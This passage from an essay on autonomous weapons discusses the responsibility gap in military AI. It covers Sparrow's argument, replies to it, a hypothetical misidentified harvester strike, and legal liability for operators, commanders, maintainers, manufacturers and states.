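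China, Israel, Russia and the United States refused to sign even a weaker commitment, a joint declaration on responsible military AI, at a 2026 summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. In the article, Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft identification experiment, warns that multilateral talks could lose touch with what is happening in practice.

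### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could cause deaths for which no one could fairly be blamed. His premise was that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then asked who could be held responsible for deaths caused by a weapon that learns from experience and makes its own choices.

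The programmer cannot predict what the weapon will do after it has learned, and may have warned the buyer that it would sometimes attack the wrong target. The commander ordered the mission, but that order did not determine the machine's choice. The machine made the choice but cannot suffer, so punishing it is meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be unethical. He compared it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for a commander to control fully but cannot bear full responsibility.

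One reply is that commanders already answer for risks they cannot control in detail. An artillery officer doesn't choose where each shell lands, but is to blame for firing into a crowded market. Sparrow anticipated this reply and thought that blaming the commander becomes less fair as the machine's own choices matter more. The reply is convincing for the drones now in use, because a network with fixed settings and a measured error rate is much more like an inaccurate shell than a child soldier. A network that retrained during a mission would be closer to Sparrow's case.

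In *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013), Marcus Schulzke replied that responsibility can be shared among the people who set the conditions in which the weapon acts. The December draft of the UN text similarly holds states and individuals responsible for their decisions at all times and rules out transferring that responsibility to machines.

Establishing that people are responsible in principle is easier than holding anyone accountable in practice. After the Kabul strike, in which people made every decision, the Pentagon announced that it would punish no one. A responsibility gap can therefore exist without autonomous weapons. Onboard assessment widens this gap by dividing the work among more people, and by keeping the evidence needed to tell their mistakes apart on an aircraft that may not return.

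### One false report and five answers

Suppose that a scout drone sends the report "armoured vehicle, 90 percent" over a link of 1 kilobit per second, but doesn't send the camera image, which clearly shows a combine harvester. The operator forwards the report, the commander orders artillery fire, and the shells kill the farmer in the harvester.

| Who | What they might have done | What would point to fault |
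|---|---|---|
| Operator | Requested a picture, which would have taken 40 seconds | Orders to request one, and enough time to do it |
| Commander | Waited, used a second source or ruled out strikes based on labels alone | Knowing that farmers were at work and that nobody had seen the target |
| Library maintainer | Added farm machinery or warned that it was missing | Knowing that the drone would fly over farmland |
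| Manufacturer | Tested on civilian vehicles and built in an "unknown" label | Hiding test results that showed the confusion |

The commander has the clearest legal duty because Article 57 applies directly to the person who decides on the attack. Breaching that duty is not automatically a war crime. The crime of attacking civilians requires intent, and a commander who honestly believed the drone's label did not intend to kill a civilian. Some courts also punish recklessness, which might cover a commander who knew that most such labels were wrong. Command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent, but it doesn't apply here because a drone can't commit a crime.

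The operator may face discipline for ignoring a procedure. If the system had no way to request a picture, the operator only passed on a message, and the question is whether whoever chose that system is responsible. If the library maintainer gave a written warning ("not tested on farm machinery"), much of the responsibility shifts to the officer who received it and sent the drone anyway. If the maintainer gave no warning, the maintainer made perhaps the most important mistake, but criminal law will rarely apply to a mistake made months earlier and far from the battlefield.

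Manufacturers have strong protection from liability, at least in the United States. A 1988 Supreme Court ruling usually lets a contractor avoid liability for a design the government approved, as long as the contractor built what was ordered and disclosed the dangers it knew about. Relatives of passengers killed on Iran Air 655 sued the government and companies that had helped build the air-defence system of the ship that shot down the plane. An appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat.

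Under Additional Protocol I, the state remains responsible for everything its armed forces do and is liable for compensation when they violate the rules. A court can hold the state liable without first finding one person guilty, which answers part of Sparrow's objection. It must still find a violation, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. A government can also pay compensation without a proven violation. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iran Air victims without admitting legal liability.

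A military could partly settle who is responsible before take-off by requiring a named officer to approve any mission in which people may fire based on the software's labels alone. The approval would state the software's measured error rate, the kinds of objects it was not tested on and the area where the permission applies. A reasonable decision could still lead to a farmer's death, but investigators would know who accepted that risk and what that officer knew about it.
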